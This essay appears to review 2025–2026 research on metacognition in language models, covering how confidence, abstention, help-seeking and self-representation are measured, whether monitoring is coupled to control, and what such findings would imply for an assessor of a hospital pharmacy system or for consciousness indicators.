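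Five models, four of them versions of Google's Gemini, kept nearly all their answers, whether right or wrong. Cacioli calls this pattern "consistent with monitoring without control", but it is equally consistent with no monitoring at all. The delta would be near zero both for a model that estimates very well whether it is right but keeps any answer with more than a 5 per cent chance of being correct, and for a model that has no such estimate and keeps everything. The bets don't help to distinguish the two, because betting is also a decision that depends on the model's policy.

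An experimenter could tell these two models apart by measuring monitoring separately on the same questions, for example with the probabilities that Kumaran and colleagues used. Cacioli plans such a study but had no access to these probabilities for many of the models. An experimenter could also penalize models for keeping wrong answers. The sample questions in the paper don't mention such a penalty, so a model that keeps every answer isn't necessarily making a mistake. If it began to withdraw mainly its wrong answers once there was a penalty, it must already have had information about which answers were wrong.

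The same problem affects Cacioli's claim that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 monitor their answers but don't regulate their behaviour beforehand. In the sixth group, a correct direct answer earns one point, a hint halves the credit, and declining earns a quarter of a point, so a model with a better than even chance of being right should answer directly. These models scored 0.91 and 0.84 on that group, so answering directly nearly every time was close to the best policy.

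Measures that ignore right answers have a different weakness. On its Omniscience benchmark, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reports how often a model guesses when it is unable to answer correctly, calculated as wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose that two models each know the answers to 50 of 100 questions. The first abstains on 45 of the questions it doesn't know and 5 of those it does. It gives 5 wrong answers and abstains 50 times, so its guessing rate is 5/55, or about 9 per cent. The second abstains on nine questions in ten, regardless of what it knows. It gives 5 wrong answers and abstains 90 times, so its rate is only 5/95, or about 5 per cent. A model that always abstained would have a perfect score of zero. The guessing rate is useful to someone worried about false answers, but a low rate is not a sign that control depends on monitoring.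 The withdraw delta, with abstaining in place of withdrawing, would be 80 points for the first model and zero for the second.

### Separating monitoring from the difficulty of the task

It is easier to notice one's mistakes in an easy task than in a hard one, so a model may seem to monitor itself well merely because it is good at the task. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, corrected for this with measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on noisy evidence. In one of their tasks, a model has to say whether someone has deleted the word "the" from a sentence. Let H be how often it says "deleted" when this is true and F how often it says so when it is false. If z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, the model's ability to tell the sentences apart is

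d′ = z(H) − z(F),

and its reluctance to say "deleted" is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. These ratings can be used to calculate meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce them. If the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1, the ratings use all the information behind the answers. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 had ratios from about 0.65 to 0.90 across three tasks, so their ratings used much, but not all, of the available information about whether their answers were right.

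In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt tasks and then rate them in several ways besides confidence. A model's ratings of how much effort a task had taken, or of how able it was to do the task, usually predicted failure better than its confidence did. A model with uninformative confidence ratings may therefore have more information about its performance than those ratings reflect.

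To study control, Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two possible answers carried a high risk. In most cases the models then gave that answer less often. They could have switched some answers at random, but d′ helps to rule that out. Suppose a model starts with H at 84 per cent and F at 16 per cent, so d′ is about 2. If it switches half of its "deleted" answers at random, H falls to 42 per cent and F to 8 per cent, and d′ drops to about 1.2. If it instead demands stronger evidence before answering "deleted", H might fall to 50 per cent and F to 2.3 per cent, which leaves d′ at about 2. In most comparisons the researchers found no clear change in d′, so the models had probably given up their least certain answers first.

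This is good evidence that the strength of a model's evidence affects how it responds to risk. But the model's evidence is about the sentence, and a first-order explanation fits the result well. The model only has to require clearer signs of a missing word before it reports one, as Jozefowiez and colleagues' learner only has to compare payoffs. Servajean and Servajean make no claim about whether the models genuinely monitor themselves.

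### Costs and planted doubts

When Liu, Gani and colleagues surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* (July 2026), researchers still did not agree on what "metacognition" meant for language models. Results on monitoring were mixed, and models often failed to adapt their behaviour even when they had information about how hard a task was. Two later experiments tested the connection between monitoring and behaviour, one by changing the negative consequences of an action and the other by changing what the model had apparently concluded about itself.

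*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) let seven models either answer a question themselves or consult an expert. A right answer from either source earned one point, but consulting could carry a penalty. If the expert is right 80 per cent of the time and the penalty is 0.1 points, asking for help earns 0.7 points on average, so a model should ask when its own chance of being right is below 70 per cent. If the penalty is 1.5 points, even a right answer from the expert leaves the model with −0.5 points, while a wrong answer of its own scores zero, so it should never ask for help, however unsure it is.

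All seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident. But when asking was certain to lose them points, they still asked on 20.8 to 94.1 per cent of questions, depending on the model. In a wider comparison of 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, 28 clearly asked on more than 5 per cent of questions under the same condition, and 16 on more than half. The expert's reliability also made little difference to how often the seven models asked. When asking carried no penalty and the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60 to 95 per cent, their rate of asking should have risen by at least 42 percentage points, but the largest increase was 5.6 points. Some models responded more to being told that the expert would reply after zero seconds than to the rise in its accuracy.

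The models could nearly always tell which of two numbers was larger, but when the prompt stated the chance of being right, the weakest model identified it correctly only 53.7 per cent of the time. The models chose the better action only 58.5 to 69.0 per cent of the time when they had to work it out from the accuracies and costs. Giving them the expected scores raised this to between 83.4 and 99.7 per cent. However, when You and colleagues added the scores to real questions, the models answered fewer of them correctly.

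The language models' requests for help depended on their confidence, even though the models plainly didn't compare payoffs well. This makes the requests harder to explain as a comparison of payoffs, which is how sceptics could explain the rats' behaviour. Something like a habit of asking for help when unsure would explain them, and such a habit would be a coupling of monitoring and control, though a rather inflexible one. The coupling was also of little practical value in one of the tasks. An external rule that used the model's confidence in each question to choose between its answer and the expert's earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the model's own choices, but a rule that used only the model's average accuracy did just as well.

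Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested models that write out their reasoning before they act. They let a model reason about a problem and then inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" as if the model had written it. The model could then continue reasoning before it answered or called a tool, such as a search. Across nine models and two tasks, the median difference in tool use between the two sentences was 20.6 percentage points. In two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points.

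A model with a good estimate of its own ability should ignore the planted doubt on problems it can solve and heed it on those it can't. Saxena and Upadhyay checked this against how the models had done without tools. In the median case, 42 per cent of the changes in behaviour were in the right direction, only two points more than if the sentences had changed the same number of decisions at random. So what a model has apparently written about its confidence can strongly affect its behaviour without carrying any information about how well it is doing, which is control without monitoring. The models may also have had a better estimate, but if so, it did little to reduce the effect of the planted doubt.

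Similar tests now exist for agents, which are models that carry out longer tasks with tools. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) lists several. It describes KAPRO as separating an agent's judgment that it needs a tool from its use of the tool, and MIRROR as examining whether self-assessments affect which action an agent chooses. Both designs measure monitoring and control separately, which the withdraw delta does not.

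### The argument that language models have no metacognition

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue from how language models work that these models "lack metacognition entirely". On their account, a model calculates which token is likely to come next, and nothing in that calculation distinguishes true continuations from false ones. When the model writes "I'm not sure", it is producing a likely sentence, not reporting an internal signal. Unlike people, who can refrain from judging, it has to output something.

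Skeptics are right to distrust a model's statement of doubt. Ackerman designed his games with the same worry in mind, and Saxena and Upadhyay showed, by planting doubts, that a model can act on such a statement even when it has no basis. Nobody built a separate component into these models to check their answers, but training can produce abilities that no one designed, so a model may still have information about its own performance. GPT-4o's probabilities distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones well, and they also predicted when it would abstain.

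The claim that a model can't refrain from judging is harder to defend, because GPT-4o declined to answer more than half the questions when it had the option. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could object that "5", the response it gave to decline, is only another token, but the same objection would apply to a monkey, which declines a test by making another movement. In both cases, it matters whether the response depends on information about how well the animal or model is likely to do.

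Their view is more plausible as a claim about what that information represents. A probability that option 2 is correct is about the question, and most of the experiments would have the same results if the models had only such probabilities. Liu and colleagues report the related view that apparent metacognition is a by-product of copying patterns in human writing. That could explain how a model came to abstain when its confidence is low, but abstention could still depend on its confidence.

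The survey also describes more direct tests of whether a model can represent its own states. Li and colleagues gave models examples of text labelled according to the models' own activations, then tested whether they could report those activations for new text or change them when told to. The models often did better than chance, but only for a small part of their internal activity. They did better when the pattern of activation corresponded to something meaningful in the text, so they may have learned to label the text itself.

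## What each reading lets an assessor of AI conclude

Suppose a hospital pharmacy wants a language model to answer nurses' questions about medicines. It can choose among four systems that would do equally well if they had to answer every question, and it asks an assessor which of them have metacognition.

- The probed system answers every question. An engineer has trained a small classifier, known as a probe, that reads the model's activations and accurately predicts whether each answer is right. Nothing else uses the prediction.
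- The screened system is the same model with a separate program that withholds an answer if the probe's estimate is below 80 per cent.
- The abstaining system has no probe. The model itself writes "I can't answer that" when its confidence is low.
- The versatile system also uses its confidence on tasks that its training did not cover and in new kinds of action. It might redo a dose calculation, look up a medicine or ask a pharmacist.

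The last column of the table stands for the views between the two readings. It uses Shea's proposal that a signal can represent a system's own processing because of how the system uses the signal.

| System | Constitutive reading | Evidential reading | Shea's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probed | no, unless the model would act on its confidence if allowed | not shown | no, if nothing in the model uses the estimate |
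| Screened | not the model alone, but perhaps the model and program together | not shown | not the model alone, but perhaps the model and program together |
| Abstaining | yes, if confidence causes the abstention and the abstention serves an informational goal | weak evidence | yes, if the signal's use makes it about the answer being right |
| Versatile | yes, on the same conditions and over a wider range | stronger evidence | yes, with better grounds |

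The probe's success shows that the model's activations contain information about its errors. That information may be about the questions, since a probe could do well by detecting which ones concern rare medicines, where the model tends to go wrong. The engineer can check by training a second probe on the activations of a different model that reads the same questions. If it predicts the first model's errors equally well, the information isn't specific to the first model. Even specific information would not satisfy the evidential reading, because a state can carry information about uncertainty without representing it, as a student's racing pulse does. Since Fleming and Daw's idea of a separate evaluation doesn't require coupling, an assessor who uses it could reach a different verdict from one who uses Shea's account.

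The assessor has to decide whether the screened system includes the program. If it does, the system has the same coupling as the classifier that declines to label blurred photographs, and the same problems with triviality. If the system is only the model, the program doesn't count, and the pharmacy couldn't expect the model to hold back answers after moving it to other software. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares two methods: training a model to choose between answering and abstaining, and leaving the model alone while a learned selector decides whether to show its answer. It treats selecting answers better and abstaining reliably on other sets of questions as separate achievements. An engineer can choose whichever method works better, but on the constitutive reading only the trained model could have metacognition of its own.

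If metacognition consists in the coupling, the versatile system differs from the abstaining system only in its range of responses. If the coupling is only evidence for metacognition, that range matters because it rules out some simpler explanations. For example, a habit of writing "I can't answer that" after certain questions would not make a model redo a calculation. But the model could still be judging only how difficult the question is, as Perner suggested of monkeys.

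### Tests of the coupling

An assessor who holds the constitutive reading should change the model's confidence while keeping the question the same, and see whether its behaviour changes. The main danger is that the intervention changes the behaviour directly rather than through confidence, which is the problem with Kumaran and colleagues' steering experiment. This is easier to avoid with the versatile system, because the assessor can weaken the activations that correlate with confidence and check for several effects at once. A change that only made the model more likely to say "I can't answer that" would not also make it look things up.

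The assessor also has to check that the control serves an informational goal. A model might abstain when unsure because human raters liked modest answers, or because abstaining ends the conversation sooner. The assessor could ask the model questions about medicines and let it consult either a guide to medicines or a canteen menu. If low confidence makes it consult both equally often, it isn't searching in order to find the answer. Asking an expert at a guaranteed loss of points, as You and colleagues' models did, is a bad strategy but could pass this check, because the expert was likely to give the right answer.

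These tests don't require the assessor to know how the model works inside. Kumaran and colleagues propose that a model forms a level of confidence and then compares it with a threshold, and they say their account makes no claims about how the network does this. An account of this kind is enough for the constitutive reading, but someone who wants to know whether the model represents its own state needs further evidence.

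### Tests of self-representation

On the evidential reading, the assessor needs cases in which the model's internal state changes but the question doesn't. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, created such cases by pairing questions such as "What is the capital of France?" with a false claim, for example that an encyclopedia or an anonymous Reddit post gives the answer as New York. They measured how strongly a model's activations encoded each answer while it reasoned. They copied activations into a separate run of the model, in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the model went on to write about Paris or New York. The more of the copied activations produced an answer, the more dominant they considered that answer.

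The researchers then showed each model 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant an answer had been in its own activations, and asked it to label the remaining questions without explaining what the labels meant. Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B were right between 42 and 54 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Where the two models' activations differed, each predicted its own labels better than the other's. Finally, the researchers added activations that encoded the false answer, leaving the text unchanged. Gemma then gave that answer the highest label in 47 per cent of cases, up from 17 per cent. Adding an unrelated answer made little difference.

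These results rule out the explanation that the models relied only on the wording of the questions, but a first-order explanation remains. The added activations may only have made New York more prominent to the model, and the model may have learned to write "3" when one answer was prominent. It would then be like someone who calls a room hot because of the state of his body. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues say that confirming a distinct second-order mechanism would require analyzing how the network produces the labels.

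A search for self-representation should therefore also test what else the model can do with the information. Someone who believes that she is inclined to say New York can predict her answer to a related question, warn a colleague about her bias and contrast her view with someone else's. If training a model to label its activations also enabled it to do these things without further training, that would be much better evidence of self-representation than more accurate labels. On Langland-Hassan's view, the assessor should look for the step from "this question is difficult" to "I don't know the answer". The assessor could test for it with questions that are hard for most models but easy for this one, and with questions that are easy for most models but hard for this one.

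### Abstention that developers trained directly

Now suppose that the developers of the abstaining system rewarded it for declining questions about medicines that it would have answered incorrectly. On the evidential reading, its abstention is then weaker evidence of metarepresentation than it would be without that training, because a model without any metarepresentation would probably have learned to abstain under the same training. The training may still have produced metarepresentation, if that was a useful way to earn the reward, but the assessor would need other evidence of it.

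On the constitutive reading, it doesn't matter that developers trained the model to abstain, as long as its abstention now depends on its confidence. Foote and Crystal's rats also had to learn when to decline. Training strengthens the case for metacognition if we treat the coupling as a function, or if we accept Shea's proposal, because it selected the confidence signal to guide abstention. Whether a model's training counts for or against metacognition can therefore depend on the view we take.

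Training for abstention doesn't always produce the coupling. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), a standard training method taught one small model to abstain on every training problem. A new method did better, cutting a larger model's wrong answers on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, from about 79 per cent to about 9 per cent, while right answers fell by only about three percentage points. If the model originally solved the other 21 per cent, it must have abstained on about 73 per cent of the problems afterwards. Abstaining at random that often would have left it with about 6 per cent right answers instead of 18, so its abstention was highly selective.

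The model could have been selective by recognising hard problems. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives an example that avoids this problem, using repeated attempts at a single logic puzzle. A model trained without a penalty for wrong answers solved the puzzle on 40.6 per cent of attempts and gave a wrong answer on 48.4 per cent. A model trained with a moderate penalty abstained on 70.3 per cent of attempts and was wrong on 7.8 per cent, which leaves at most 21.9 per cent right. Up to 74 per cent of the answers it gave were therefore right, compared with 46 per cent for the other model. The puzzle's difficulty can't explain when the model abstained, because it was the same on every attempt. The model's abstentions probably depended on how each attempt was going, much as the rats' waiting times depended on their own perception of an odour. One puzzle is little evidence, though, and the penalty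 may also have made the model better at solving it.

According to the same study, the penalty produced explicit self-monitoring language that never appeared without it. Nobody had to reward these sentences directly, so they are slightly better evidence of metarepresentation than sentences scripted by a developer. But the model was presumably trained on human writing that contains many expressions of doubt, and rewarding abstention also reinforces whatever the model tends to write just before it abstains.

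### Whether trained abstention carries over

Transfer to new tasks could restore some of the lost evidence, because the developers did not reward the model for abstaining on those tasks. The results so far are mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned from example responses often fails to carry over to other subjects, and that further training can erode it. But *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports a model that became better at declining unanswerable questions on two benchmarks not used in its training. The model trained on mathematics in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* also declined unanswerable questions about history, medicine and geography.

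However, unanswerable questions are a poor test of self-knowledge. If a nurse asks how much of a medicine to give a child but doesn't mention the child's weight, nobody can answer, and a model can decline by detecting that information is missing, without assessing its own knowledge. Questions that other models can answer but the tested model can't are a better test.

A high F1 score alone doesn't establish that a model is selective about which questions it declines. The score combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. If half the questions in a test are unanswerable, a model that declines everything scores 0.667. The mathematics model's score rose from 0.472 to 0.677 as the setting that encouraged abstention increased, while an untrained model of the same size and family scored 0.590.

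A trained signal may also carry different information in new settings. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), researchers trained ten models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, and training greatly strengthened the link. On questions close to the training data, their confidence then tracked whether they were right, but on more distant questions it tracked how consistently they gave the same answer. If a model named the same wrong antidote nine times out of ten on a distant question, its confidence could therefore be high when it should be low.

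On the constitutive reading, such a model monitors itself less well on distant questions, and abstention based on its confidence would be less reliable there. On the evidential reading, the distant questions may be more interesting, because consistency is a fact about the model's own answers rather than about antidotes. But a first-order explanation is possible here too. A model that merely assigns probabilities to several antidotes will answer consistently when one of them has most of the probability, and its confidence could come directly from those probabilities.

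### When a system doesn't regulate itself

The readings also support different conclusions when a model rarely abstains. Kumaran and colleagues left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4 per cent of questions when given the option. If that reflects a lack of coupling between monitoring and control, then on the constitutive reading Llama lacks metacognition in this task. On the evidential reading, the result shows at most that Llama didn't use whatever representation of its own uncertainty it may have had.

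Because Gemma's abstention depended so much on the wording of an instruction, an assessor who treats the coupling as a disposition has to vary the instructions, penalties and available actions before concluding that a system lacks it. On the constitutive reading, these tests can eventually settle whether the system has metacognition, but on the evidential reading they can't.

The verdict on a single model can also vary with the kind of question. In Cacioli's battery, GLM-5 withdrew wrong answers no more often than right ones on the calibration questions, but 59 percentage points more often on the questions about social understanding. Someone who holds the constitutive reading can say that GLM-5 showed metacognition in the second group and not in the first, though each result comes from a single run. A defender of the evidential reading would more naturally say that GLM-5 either can represent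 its own mental states and uses that ability unevenly, or lacks the ability and has learned to withdraw certain kinds of answers. It would be odd to say that the model had the ability only when the questions were about other people.

A model that doesn't hold back wrong answers is dangerous for the pharmacy under either reading. But if the probe works, "not shown" is a more useful verdict than "absent", because it gives the engineers a reason to look for information that could be used to hold back those answers. "Absent" could lead them to think there is no such information. The assessor can avoid this misunderstanding by reporting monitoring and control separately.

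### Metacognition as an indicator of consciousness

Some researchers use metacognition to assess whether an AI system might be conscious. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up a list of indicators based on neuroscientific theories of consciousness. A system with more of the indicators is a better candidate for consciousness, but none of them is proof. Two concern metacognition, and both come from higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious only if the system in some way monitors or represents it. HOT-2 requires metacognitive monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptions from noise. HOT-3 requires an agent that forms beliefs, acts on them, and is strongly disposed to update them in line with this monitoring.

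Because the list separates the two, monitoring counts as metacognitive even if nothing acts on it, which seems to favour the evidential reading. But the theory behind these indicators, perceptual reality monitoring, connects them more closely. According to this theory, the brain automatically tags some of its perceptual activity as real and treats the rest as imagination or noise. The tag means "real" because the whole system tends to believe whatever carries it, so its content comes from its use. It represents another representation without needing a concept of perception. The indicators therefore rest on something very close to Shea's position, in which the coupling is part of what makes monitoring a metarepresentation.

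The control in HOT-3 also differs from abstention. The pharmacy's abstaining system might decline to say whether two medicines interact and then, a few lines later, recommend a dose on the assumption that they don't. It would then have withheld an answer without revising the belief behind it. The system's confidence also concerns facts about medicines, whereas HOT-2 is about perception. Even the versatile system could pass every test of the coupling and still have neither indicator.

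Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues designed their experiments to test HOT-3. They defined a belief as a representation that guides what a model writes, whether or not the model treats it as true. When they amplified the answer a model had not chosen, its final output shifted towards that answer in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. That supports the part of HOT-3 about acting on beliefs.

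For the part about monitoring, they also measured conflict between the two answers. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the dominance of each answer at some point in the reasoning, the conflict there is

c = φ₁ · φ₂ · (1 − |φ₁ − φ₂|).

The conflict is about 0.50 when the dominances are 0.8 and 0.7, but only about 0.02 when they are 0.8 and 0.1. When instructed to trust the user in case of conflict, Llama adopted the user's false claim in 39 per cent of low-conflict cases and 53 per cent of high-conflict ones. When instructed to trust its own knowledge, it adopted the false claim in 11 per cent of low-conflict cases and 7 per cent of high-conflict ones. Llama therefore followed both instructions more closely when there was more conflict.

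This fits the idea that Llama detected the conflict and responded to it. But applying the instruction could instead have raised the measured conflict, because a model applying it will probably mention both answers as it reasons. The result also concerns which answer Llama gave, whereas HOT-3 requires monitoring to change beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues say that how a second-order mechanism would do that is still unknown, so the evidence for HOT-3 is weakest on the coupling itself. The researchers add that even fully meeting the indicator would not prove that a model is conscious.

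### What a positive verdict says about self-awareness

Definitions of metacognition can make a finding that an AI system has metacognition sound more impressive than it is. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi et al., 2025), a review of research on language models, defines metacognition in one place as the ability to represent and reason about one's own cognitive state, and in another as the ability to monitor and regulate cognitive processes. A reader could easily take passing a test of the second ability as evidence of the first. The review does treat self-awareness as something further, which requires at least that a system combine different kinds of information into a coherent identity and have knowledge about itself that it can state, such as that certain actions and memories are its own.

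The abstaining system could meet the constitutive reading's requirements without any of this. A positive verdict on that reading would give the pharmacy some reason to rely on the system's abstentions, at least for questions like those in the tests. A positive verdict on the evidential reading would imply more, because a system that represents its own uncertainty as uncertainty is aware of at least one of its mental states. It might still not know which model it is or what it told another nurse an hour ago. Neither verdict would show that being unsure feels like anything to the system.

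In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) built simulated agents with a component called a self-model. An agent saw a noisy cue in a small grid, moved to one of two zones to classify it, and then gave its confidence, which counted as a bet if it was above 0.5. The self-model received a summary of the agent's memory, its intended action and two measures of uncertainty. Phua trained the agent's confidence to predict whether its decision would be right. Given one right decision and one wrong one, the agent was more confident in the right one 92 per cent of the time. Without the self-model, that figure fell to chance, but the agents still classified about 88 per cent of the cues correctly.

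Phua compares the damaged agents to people with blindsight. The comparison is loose because the confidence output received input only from the self-model, so removing the self-model was bound to make the agent's confidence constant (it stayed at about 0.54). The experiment does show that an agent can lose its monitoring and keep its skill. But the intact self-model only had to predict whether the next decision would be right, which it could do without representing the agent as a thing with a past or a mind, and Phua stresses that the agents are not conscious.
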